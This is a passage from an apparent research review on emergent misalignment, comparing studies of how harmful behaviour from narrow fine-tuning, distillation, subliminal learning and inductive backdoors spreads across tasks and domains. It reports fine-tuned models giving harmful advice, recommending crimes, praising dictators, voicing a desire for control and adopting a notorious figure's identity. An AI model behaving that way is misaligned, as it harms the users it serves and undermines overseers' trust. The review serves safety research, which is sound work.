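Some test cells are easier to misalign than others, so it is fairer to compare teachers within a column, where the test cell is the same. On medical tutoring, the misalignment rate was 53.0% with a teacher that shared only the task (finance tutoring) and 44.2% with one that shared only the domain (medical advice). For Llama students tested on financial advice, the rate was 63.5% with a teacher that shared only the task (medical advice) and 46.0% with one that shared only the domain (finance critique).

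Domain still mattered. On finance tutoring, the finance tutoring teacher led to a misalignment rate 16 points higher than the medical tutoring teacher did. On medical advice, the medical tutoring teacher led to a rate 18 points higher than the finance one did. The sports summaries don't fit a simple rule that matching the task leads to a higher rate, because the finance tutoring teacher produced more misaligned summaries (42.0%) than the teacher trained on sports summarization (24.5%).

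#### Teacher and text

Distillation also lets researchers change the text while keeping the same teacher. In one test, the medical tutoring model supplied the probabilities, but a model misaligned on sports summaries had written the text. The student's rates, in the order of the columns above, were 61.5%, 42.8%, 76.0% and 26.5%, almost the same as when the medical tutoring model supplied both. With the two models' roles reversed, the rates were 5.0%, 5.8%, 20.8% and 19.5%.

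The training text did affect how much misalignment the student acquired. Llama's misalignment rate was 6.7% before training. It averaged 31.8% in students trained on answers to 7,500 maths problems, and 71.5% in students trained on only 1,200 answers to the broader prompts. For distillation, then, comparing the training text with a test domain would be a poor way to predict where misalignment will appear. Knowing what the teacher had learned would be more useful.

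#### Good behaviour spreads everywhere

Askin and colleagues then fine-tuned the misaligned models a second time, on harmless answers. Such answers from almost any cell reduced misalignment to near zero, regardless of which cell had caused it. Distillation from a harmless teacher had the same effect, even when it used the harmful text that had misaligned the student. In Llama, this distillation lowered the average misalignment rate from 75.3% to 3.3%.

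If shared structure limited where a behaviour could spread, we would expect it to limit good behaviour too. The researchers suggest the difference may arise because the models had extensive safety training before the experiment. A little harmless data may return a model to a default that already covers every task. That would be a general change of character and would not require the cells to match.

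### Is a task a relational structure?

The results fit the earlier relation counts, in which financial advice shared all four relations with medical advice and a summary shared only one. The behaviour also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, although they are different tasks. Askin and colleagues suggest that this is because both kinds of answer can tell the user directly what to do. If so, the relation between the assistant and the user explains the result better than the name of the task.

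However, each task in this dataset also had its own format. Advice prompts describe a personal situation and ask "should I" or "how should I". Summarization prompts contain a passage in quotation marks, and critique prompts contain a text for the model to judge. The design separates task from topic, but a model could still tell these tasks apart by their layout, without representing relations such as who advises whom.

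The relations also depend on whether one describes the prompts or the answers. One passage in the data warned against holding too many shares in one's employer, and the harmful summary called doing so "a powerful and effective strategy". Unlike a faithful summary, which recommends nothing, this one recommends an investment whose cost the reader would bear. Summarization would therefore be closer to advice if one counted relations in the harmful answers, although training on summarization produced the least misalignment.

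### Worlds with known similarities

Askin and colleagues built artificial worlds to control similarity directly, and trained small transformers on them from scratch. The basic unit is a step, which stands for an idea such as a symptom. Each step can be expressed by several short strings of symbols, and the network receives only one of these strings. A domain consists of 16 steps and the probabilities of moving from one to another. A prompt is a task label followed by a sequence of three to six steps from a domain. The task determines which steps the network should output.

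Every task has two valid answers. In one task, answer 1 is the last step in the sequence and answer 2 is the first. The researchers treated answer 1 as aligned and answer 2 as misaligned, although neither is harmful in itself. They pretrained a network on both answers, trained it to give answer 1 everywhere, and then trained it briefly on answer 2 in one cell.

The first world had five domains and six tasks. On the trained task, answers of the second kind rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other tasks, they rose by about 0 to 78 points.

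The second world had graded similarities. For two domains with tables of transition probabilities T_a and T_b, similarity was

$$\text{sim}(a,b)=1-\frac{\lVert T_a-T_b\rVert_1}{\lVert T_a\rVert_1+\lVert T_b\rVert_1}$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Two domains that share half of their transitions, by weight, score 0.5. Three test domains had similarities to the training domain of 0.40, 0.21 and 0.09.

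For each graded task, the researchers chose a different half of the 64 steps, and the correct answer was the first step in the sequence that belonged to that half. The similarity between two tasks was the number of steps their halves shared, divided by the number in at least one of them. If two halves of 32 steps share 28, the similarity is 28/36, or 0.78. The other two test tasks had similarities of 0.60 and 0.33. Misalignment spread further when the tasks or domains were more similar, but changing the task reduced it more than changing the domain.

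#### What these similarities leave out

The domain measure compares transitions between the same steps, so it differs from structural overlap. Two domains with identical patterns of transitions but no steps in common would have a structural overlap of 1 and a similarity of 0 on this measure. The measure for the graded tasks isn't structural overlap either, because the tasks all have the same rule ("choose the first step that belongs to the set") and differ only in which steps belong. Something other than their relations must therefore explain the decline in spread between them.

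Two other tasks test shared structure better, although they weren't designed to. The first is the one described above, in which answer 1 is the last step and answer 2 is the first. The second asks for the step that makes up more than half of the sequence, or for a different one. When no step does, the answers are again the last and first steps. A step can never directly follow itself in these worlds, so no step can make up more than half of a sequence of four or six, and one rarely does in a sequence of three or five. The two tasks therefore have the same rule for most prompts.

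Although the two tasks share a rule, training on the first raised misaligned answers by an average of 37 points on that task but by no more than about 5 points on the second. The network may have learned the tasks separately because they have different labels at the start of the prompt and different endings to their answers. Lin and colleagues' models similarly failed to apply a procedure they had learned on graphs to the same problem stated in words.

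#### Tasks the network has learned well

In the first world, misalignment spread further across domains for tasks that the network had performed more accurately before the harmful training. The relationship weakened but remained when the researchers divided the spread by the amount of misalignment in the trained cell. There were only six tasks, so this finding is tentative. Askin and colleagues suggest that a network uses the same computation in every domain for a task it has learned well, and more domain-specific computations for a task it hasn't.

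For the hardest task in the second world, average misalignment outside the trained cell rose from about 7% to 15% when the share of answer 2 in the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. For the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. As with Mehri and Schütze's facts, the spread depended partly on what the network had already learned.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether harmful behaviour appears mainly on prompts that the original model represents in much the same way as the training prompts. They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied the components that tasks share.

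They recorded the original model's activation at the last word position of each training prompt and averaged these to get a centre μ. They defined a test prompt's distance from the training data as one minus the cosine between its activation and μ.

The test prompts were 822 real requests to chatbots. The team selected them from 2,000 by keeping those that a model told to be evil had answered harmfully. Another model scored each of the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). In each of the 12 settings, the team fine-tuned one of six models (14 to 32 billion parameters) on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

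In all 12 settings, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. For the same models before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the closer prompts weren't simply ones that already drew more harmful answers.

#### How strong is the correlation?

The figure of −0.73 describes groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages. Averaging makes sense when individual scores are noisy, and these were: the judge model's scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with a person's. But it also makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. If r is the correlation for single prompts, and the influences unrelated to distance are independent, the correlation between averages of n prompts is roughly

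$$r_{\text{bin}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+(1-r^2)/n}}$$

With 20 prompts per bin, a correlation of −0.23 across single prompts would become −0.73 across bin averages. Distance could then identify regions where harm is more likely, but it would poorly predict harm for any particular prompt.

The team also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each setting. The correlation was negative across many layers, so the pattern doesn't depend on choosing one particular layer. But finding the best layer requires harmfulness scores from the fine-tuned model. Someone forecasting before training would have to choose a layer without those scores and should expect a weaker correlation.

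The correlation also depends on the distance measure. For Gemma models trained on insecure code, using straight-line distance reversed the correlation's sign. Their activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measured differences in length.

#### What distance might be measuring

Prompts closer to the training data may also have given the model more freedom in how to respond. To check this, the team had a model score how open-ended each prompt was, from requests to repeat a passage to requests for a poem. For the medical, financial and sports datasets, more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, so part of the correlation may reflect how much room the prompts left for harm, as in Askin and colleagues' labels. The team found no such link for insecure code, so open-endedness is unlikely to explain the correlation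 there.

Small changes to the wording pose a bigger problem, because distance did not predict which ones would draw more harmful answers. Li and colleagues added one or a few random word pieces to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 different ways. The harmfulness scores for versions of a single question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance did no better at predicting the results for paraphrases.

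The random additions left the topic and relations in each question unchanged, so neither topic similarity nor structural overlap could have predicted these differences. A forecast based on either would have to predict averages over many wordings.

#### The same content as code

To test the effect of format, the team rewrote training data while trying to keep its content. For example, they turned a question about whether new supplements affect blood donation into a request for a function that decides whether someone is eligible to donate. They did the same with a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and turned insecure code into conversational advice. Models trained on the code versions were on average 52.5% less misaligned than models trained on the conversational versions.

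This is strong evidence that the form of the training data matters, but rewriting advice as code changes more than the format. In the original, a person asks about their own health and may suffer from the answer. In the code version, a programmer asks for a function, and the harm would fall on whoever uses it later. The rewriting removes some of the relations between assistant and user, so either format or relational structure could explain the result.

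The aesthetic preferences are a more informative test because they involve no advice or risk of harm. The team estimated the direction in activation space that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones in each Qwen model. The directions for medical advice and aesthetic preferences, which share a conversational format but few relations, had an average cosine of 0.80. The average was 0.46 for medical advice and its code version, so by this measure a shared format mattered more than shared content.

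#### An evil character?

Li and colleagues also argue against explaining the behaviour as a general evil character. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which were either told to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The average correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness was −0.75 for fine-tuning, −0.08 for the instruction and +0.43 for the examples. If fine-tuning worked like the instruction, distance should not have mattered.

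OLMo was an exception to the average, with the instruction producing a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning did. A character acquired through training might also appear more readily with some prompts than with others, and the results count only against one that is equally evil everywhere.

### Fitted predictors and forecasts

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict how harmless a model's answers to each prompt would be after fine-tuning. They trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code, then tested them on either 320 prompts from a benchmark of harmful behaviour or 1,414 ordinary questions.

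For each prompt, they took an activation from before the fine-tuning, measured how strongly it pointed along each of 150 random directions, and squared the results. They then predicted the scores from these squared values using lasso regression, which fits a weighted sum and sets many of the weights to zero. On prompts left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance in scores. The typical error fell from 24.1 points to 16.4 in the best case and from 24.0 to 20.8 in the worst.

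This shows that the original activations contain information about which prompts will go wrong. But the regression learned its weights from the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts, so it can fill in that model's missing scores but can't predict them before the model is trained. A forecast would require fitting the weights on some fine-tuned models and testing them on a model trained on different data. The regression also predicted final scores rather than the change from before training. Some prompts may draw worse answers with or without fine-tuning, and predicting those correctly would raise the explained variance without showing anything about transfer.

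Li and colleagues fitted a predictor of their own because distance had failed on reworded prompts. They subtracted the training centre from each activation and looked for the direction along which harmfulness increased most consistently:

$$v=\arg\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl((x_i-\mu)\cdot w-y_i\bigr)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where xᵢ is the original model's activation for prompt i, yᵢ is the fine-tuned model's harmfulness score on that prompt, and α limits the size of the weights. This direction, fitted on the 822 chatbot prompts, did predict differences between versions of the eight questions. It too requires scores from the finished model.

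| Predictor | Needs scores from the fine-tuned model? | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (Li and colleagues) | Only to choose the layer | Bins of chatbot prompts | Correlation of −0.73 |
| Distance (Li and colleagues) | No fitted weights | Altered versions of a question | Correlations of −0.23 to +0.07 |
| Fitted direction (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Altered versions of a question | Correlations of 0.33 to 0.75 |
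| Lasso regression (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Held-out prompts | 22% to 52% of variance |

Distance comes closest to predicting where unwanted behaviour will spread, but it only ranks prompts for a given model and training set. The correlation of −0.73 does not indicate which of two training sets will do more damage.

Zhang and colleagues also examined why nearby prompts might change together. They found the 128 main directions of variation among the training prompts' original activations and calculated how much of each test prompt's activation lay along them. Test prompts with more overlap shifted more like the training prompts. At a middle layer, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% when random directions were used. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. These results support the kernel explanation of why prompts with similar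 activations change together, but similar shifts in activations don't necessarily mean equally harmful answers.

### Measured misalignment depends on the test prompts

All of these results depend on how the researchers prompted the models. Zhang and colleagues asked a Qwen model trained on insecure code how to make a quick buck, and its answers averaged 79.8 out of 100 for harmlessness. The average was 96.6 when the prompt required the answer in a structured data format and 73.7 when it supplied a template like the ones in the training data. Before fine-tuning, the average was at least 97 in all three formats. A test that used only one format could make the same model look safe or unsafe.

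Prompt length has a similar effect. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that studies disagree about whether adding harmless training data prevents misalignment largely because of how they test for it. Lengthening the test prompts substantially changed the measured rate. The paper also identified a region of activation space that predicted which harmless datasets would work. Rewriting other harmless data to fall within that region reduced misalignment in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. This is better evidence than a correlation that representations matter, because the researchers changed the data's position themselves.

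*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* tested how much a single misalignment rate leaves out by tracking eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in 104 combinations of model and training set. It measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to increase. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight standard questions, the largest difference between them in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what chance in the choice of test items would produce. Averaged over eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code left the standard rate at zero but raised discrimination by 0.18. The standard rate is still a reasonable measure of how much a model has changed, since its rank correlation with the average size of the changes was 0.84, but a study of where behaviour spreads should measure each behaviour separately.

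Models can also become somewhat misaligned after training on harmless data. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that a model trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%). Published rates for some models trained on malicious code are similar. A small amount of misalignment in a distant domain is therefore weak evidence that a specific behaviour has spread there.

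#### When topic takes over

Askin and colleagues found that domain mattered less than task, but every example in their harmful training sets was harmful. Mixed training data can reverse this. *Conditional misalignment* describes GPT-4o models trained on recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of answers to a question about making money in the maritime industry.

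Every training example had the same task and format, so only the subject separated the poisonous recipes from the safe ones. The toy model from the discussion of gradients behaves the same way. If 70% of a prompt's squared length encodes the relation, adding harmless recipes on one topic to training on harmful recipes on another raises harm on a different task about the harmful topic from 0.30 to 0.59 and lowers harm in recipes on a new topic from 0.70 to 0.41.

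Format can also affect how often misaligned answers appear. When the researchers mixed insecure code with harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. With that 90% mix, asking for the answer as a piece of Python text raised the rate to 25.0%. In *ContextLift* (2026), adding general harmless data to harmful training sets reduced misaligned answers from 34–38% to 1.9–5.6%. A single sentence that hinted at the training domain raised the rate back to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

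These results imply that no fixed ranking of topic, format and relations will predict spillover for every training set. Spillover depends in large part on which of them distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones in the training data.

### Structure, format and distance

The strongest evidence for shared structure comes from Askin and colleagues' grid, where harmful behaviour spread from medicine to finance more easily than from advice to summaries. This evidence is indirect because each task had its own format, and in the artificial worlds two tasks with nearly the same rule hardly affected each other. Li and colleagues showed that format has a large effect, but their rewriting also changed some of the relations. None of these studies changed the relations while keeping both topic and format fixed, which would be needed to separate the effect of shared relations from that of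 format.

Distance in the original model has so far predicted the spread of unwanted behaviour better than any description of the data, at least for groups of prompts, but this doesn't show which kind of similarity is responsible. The cause may not matter to someone who only needs to know which prompts to test after fine-tuning. It matters more for a new model or new kind of training data, where there may be no earlier results to show whether distance still works.

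## What spreads without a structural match?

Fine-tuning can spread behaviour between domains with no obvious shared structure. A model trained only on lists of numbers can acquire the favourite animal of the model that wrote them. A model trained on harmless facts about one person's life can start answering unrelated questions as that person. A model trained to write insecure code can start praising dictators, though the two have little in common. In these cases fine-tuning may change something general about the model, such as its character, which then affects its answers on every subject.

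### Features for a bad character

Wang and colleagues looked for a change of this kind inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle layer, and then:

1. measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code;
2. kept the 1,000 features whose activity rose most;
3. added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether theirs improved;
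4. read the pretraining texts that most activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the toxic persona feature. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

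Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Imitating a reckless character makes bad medical advice more likely, so training on such advice strengthens the features for that character. That character also recommends crimes, so the model starts recommending them too. This account doesn't require any match between the roles in medicine and those in a bank robbery.

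Results from repairing misaligned models also fit this account. After 35 small training steps on correct health advice, a model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. With secure code, the rate was 0.1%. But after longer training, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good data from either domain removed nearly all the general misalignment, but how much of the trained behaviour remained depended more on the domain.

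A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features whose activity fell most, many of which related to explaining things or giving advice. Restoring the feature that had fallen most brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, and the answers stayed coherent. Subtracting such features from the original model often did little to misalign it, so a model doesn't seem to become malicious just by losing the assistant's usual manner.

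The new character varied between models. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Some of this difference may arise because the two kinds of training data came from different procedures. But if fine-tuning only switched a single evil character on or off, we would not expect the difference.

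### Removing a persona from the activations

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf instead extracted a persona from a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether misalignment could develop without that persona.

To extract the persona, Nadaf had the model write an answer under a neutral instruction. The model then read this answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. The answer was the same both times, so any difference between the activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences for many answers and found the four directions that accounted for most of their variation. All combinations of these four directions form a subspace.

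Nadaf repeated the procedure in four domains, including code, and compared the resulting subspaces. If the columns of U and V are the four directions for two domains, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others in its set, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(U,V)=\frac14\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same. Each activation has 5,120 entries, so two random subspaces would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. Persona subspaces from different domains had an average overlap of 0.51. Subspaces for writing style overlapped more across domains, at 0.80, but the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.18 with the shared style subspace, so the persona was mostly distinct from style.

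Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step:

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h$$

Subtracting the part of the activation h that lies in the subspace reduced misaligned answers to questions outside the training domain from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave a rate of 27.5%. Adding the persona to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random vector produced none.

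The 0.0% is weaker evidence than it seems because the model also stopped giving bad advice in the training domain, where the share of answers showing the trained behaviour fell from 90% to 0%. Removing the subspace may therefore have prevented the model from learning the behaviour at all, leaving nothing to spread. The random subspace may also have held much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace did. Removing the persona from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so a trained model can express misalignment in other ways.

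Adding the persona doesn't have this problem, since it made an untrained model misaligned on many subjects. This result shows that a change of character is enough to cause broad misalignment, but not that fine-tuning normally causes it this way.

### Why the general solution may be easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and remain harmless otherwise, and its training examples would not count against it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) asks why fine-tuning tends to produce the general behaviour instead. To obtain a narrow version for comparison, the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour:

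$$L=L_{\text{bad advice}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to subjects outside the training domain and discourages the model from changing its answers there. The researchers then compared the directions in activation space that produced the narrow and the general behaviour.

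The general solution was more efficient, as measured by its lower loss on the training data, and more stable, as measured by its greater robustness to perturbation. The general direction also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pretraining data.

The toy model from the discussion of gradients shows how a general solution can require a smaller weight change than a narrow one and be less sensitive to proportional errors. Suppose that 70% of every prompt's squared length is common to all prompts and 30% depends on the topic. The general solution is the smallest weight change that raises harm on medical prompts to 1. It has length 1 and also raises harm on every other topic to 0.7. The narrow solution has to keep the model harmless on many other topics, so it can use only the medical part of the prompt and must have length 1/√0.3, or about 1.83. An error equal to 10%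 of the weight change's length can shift the medical output by up to 0.18 for the narrow solution, compared with 0.10 for the general one.

Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to search for narrow solutions. None of the runs that learned the training task well had better alignment on other questions at a similar or lower training loss, so ordinary changes to training may not be enough to keep a behaviour narrow.

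Neither study rules out a role for shared relations. The model could have learned to be harmful whenever the user asks for advice, which is broader than being harmful about medicine but narrower than being harmful about everything. The comparison with a narrow solution didn't test that possibility separately. Shared relations could also partly explain why a general solution is efficient, if the model processes advice on all subjects with the same features.

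The researchers also stress that experts surveyed before publication failed to predict emergent misalignment. If people judge similarity partly by shared relations, as research on analogy suggests, then the experts' sense of shared structure didn't help them foresee it. But nobody asked them to list relations or calculate an overlap, so the survey is stronger evidence against human intuition than against a structural score.

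### Numbers that transmit a preference

Subliminal learning, which Askin and colleagues produced with filtered answers, can also happen when the training data seem to have nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats.
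2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After fine-tuning on lists of numbers, the student often answers "cat" to questions about animals. The lists and the questions share neither a topic nor any obvious relations, so neither surface similarity nor structural overlap would predict this.

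#### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the case where teacher and student start with identical weights. Let g be the gradient of the trait. The teacher acquires the trait by taking one small step, εg. Let J be a table of how fast each output on the number prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about εJg. The student takes one gradient step of size η towards these new outputs:

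$$\Delta\theta_{\text{student}}=\eta\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Jg,\qquad \Delta\text{trait}=g\cdot\Delta\theta_{\text{student}}=\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert Jg\rVert^2\ge0$$

To a first approximation, the student's trait never moves in the opposite direction, because a squared length can't be negative. The trait grows whenever the teacher's new trait has changed the outputs the student learns from, whatever the prompts are about.

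Suppose there are two weights, with g = (1, 2) and J = (3, 1). Then Jg is 5, the student's step is proportional to (15, 5), and its trait grows by 15 + 10 = 25 units. If the student came from a different starting model, its trait might depend on the weights as (1, −4) instead of (1, 2). The same step would then change the trait by 15 − 20 = −5 units, so the guarantee would fail.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a teacher network learns to recognize handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that play no part in the task. A student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce only these extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student still learns to recognize digits, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), though the theorem about this effect covers only one training step. *Quantum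 Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher may become harder for the student to follow if its weights move far from their shared starting point.

#### Does the student need the same starting model?

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights, because only a network with the same weights can trace a pattern in the numbers back to the bias that produced it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer without shared starting weights, but it was much weaker. The table gives their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

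| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among these students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, compared with a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

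In the Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. The team replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies, and the student still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Random draws contain no relation between one number and the next, so this transfer could not have depended on such relations. In the OLMo models, the student acquired only 5% to 36% of the preference from random draws.

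The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning, although Tang and colleagues did produce it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. It also depended heavily on using the same instruction in front of the prompt in training and testing, even though it did not depend on shared content. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under the instruction "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI", it named the teacher's animal, a wolf, in up to 97.9% of answers under that instruction, but in about 1% under Qwen's default instruction.

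Subliminal learning requires training data written by a model, usually one closely related to the student. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that emergent misalignment is a different effect, even though models wrote much of the bad advice. They trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave higher scores for wrong answers, and the model became misaligned without seeing another model's text. Askin and colleagues also found that misalignment passed on through distillation still followed the teacher's task.

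### Facts that point to one person

Betley and colleagues reported two stranger cases in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). In one, they fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and it answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In the other, they fine-tuned a model on harmless personal facts that together matched a notorious historical figure, though no single fact identified the figure. The model adopted the figure's identity and views.

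The model may be inferring who would have written the data. Suppose the odds that the author is a particular person start at one in a million, and each fact in the data is certain for that person but true of only one in ten other people. Each independent fact then multiplies the odds by ten, so six make the odds even. Once the model predicts text by this person, it will also predict the person's opinions on other subjects.

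Such facts are mostly attributes of one person, not a system of relations that the model could map onto politics or history. A change in the model's character therefore fits the case better than structural overlap does. Nadaf favours a similar explanation for emergent misalignment. Insecure code that a user didn't ask for is evidence of a bad author, but the same code written for a security class is not.

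*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* tested the idea by putting the facts in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Three large open models adopted the historical figure's identity to varying degrees, so a model can infer an identity from scattered facts without being trained on them. Putting the bird names in a prompt did not shift the models to another century. That shift may therefore depend on something that only fine-tuning does.

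### Do misaligned models change in the same way?

If fine-tuning on different data strengthens one general character, the resulting models should resemble one another internally. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), took a direction for misalignment from one model's activations and removed it from models trained on other datasets, which reduced misalignment in those models too. The original model had nine very small adapters. Six contributed to general misalignment and two to misalignment in the training domain alone, so the general and narrow behaviour were at least partly separate.

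*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports similar convergence in the weights. The updates from different narrow datasets had high cosine similarities. Averages of two such models, with weights

$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_A+t\,\theta_B$$

stayed harmful for values of t between 0 and 1. If the two datasets had changed the model in unrelated ways, mixing the weights might have weakened both changes.

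*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for shared components in three models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. It ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number would be about 0.001. The overlap may not be specific to misalignment, though, because some heads may have large effects after any kind of fine-tuning.

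The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs:

| Model trained on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another preserved 59% to 119% of their effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. These percentages are rough because the test used only nine questions, but they suggest that the heads functioned similarly in all three models.

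However, all three datasets consist of bad advice in a conversational format, so a shared format or shared relations could explain the convergence as easily as a shared character. Li and colleagues found much less convergence across formats. When they took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on medical advice, misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. This result is evidence against a single misalignment direction, but it is less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' account, in which several features contribute in proportions that depend on the data.

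Comparison with role-played characters also counts against the simplest persona account, in which fine-tuning only changes which character a model adopts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that models trained on insecure code gave answers close to the top of the rating scale, quite unlike the structured answers the original models gave when playing toxic characters. Fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep up a character.

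### Could a persona be a shared relation?

Someone who thinks shared structure predicts generalization could reply that a persona is a relation between speaker and listener. An assistant that deceives its users has the same relation to all of them, whether they ask about medicine or marriage. Emergent misalignment would then also spread through shared structure.

In this general form, the reply protects the hypothesis from counterexamples but doesn't help it predict where fine-tuning generalizes. Every conversation with an assistant has a speaker and a listener, so every pair of domains would share that relation equally. The overlap score would then predict the same spread everywhere, and could not explain why bad advice spreads more easily to tutoring than to summaries. The score would also have to count traits such as recklessness, which in Gentner's terms are attributes of the speaker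 rather than relations.

The idea becomes testable if it specifies who harms whom. One could train a model to give its users advice that harms them, and another to help its users harm other people, using the same topics and format for both. If fine-tuning teaches a relation, the first model should do the most damage on questions where the user could be harmed, and the second on questions where someone else could be. If it teaches a malicious character, both models should misbehave on both kinds of question. The two sets of questions would also need to offer equal opportunity for harm.

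The evidence is mixed. The relational version would predict the different behaviour of Wang and colleagues' code and advice models, since bad advice harms the user directly. But models also became slightly misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which harm nobody, and the bird names involve no harmful relation either. A relation between speaker and listener can't account for all of these cases.

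A persona and shared relations could also work together if training changes the model's character and the domain determines how much of that change appears. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) offers some support. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, models' rates of unsafe answers to medical and do-it-yourself questions lay roughly along one line across model families and sizes, on a scale that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. The study found a consistent line for each pair of domains, so how much carries over seems to depend more on the pair than on the model. Structural overlap might predict the slopes of these lines, but so might shared format or how much room each domain leaves for harm.

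*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides more direct evidence that personas affect how far a behaviour spreads. The researchers fine-tuned models with a particular instruction in front of every prompt, and tested whether the new behaviour also appeared without it. In some cases, they first used unrelated web text to make the model's responses under that instruction more like its default responses. This brought the instructed and default personas closer together in the model's activations without adding any relations between the subjects of the prompts. The behaviour learned afterwards generalized more broadly.

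## How well can spillover be forecast before training?

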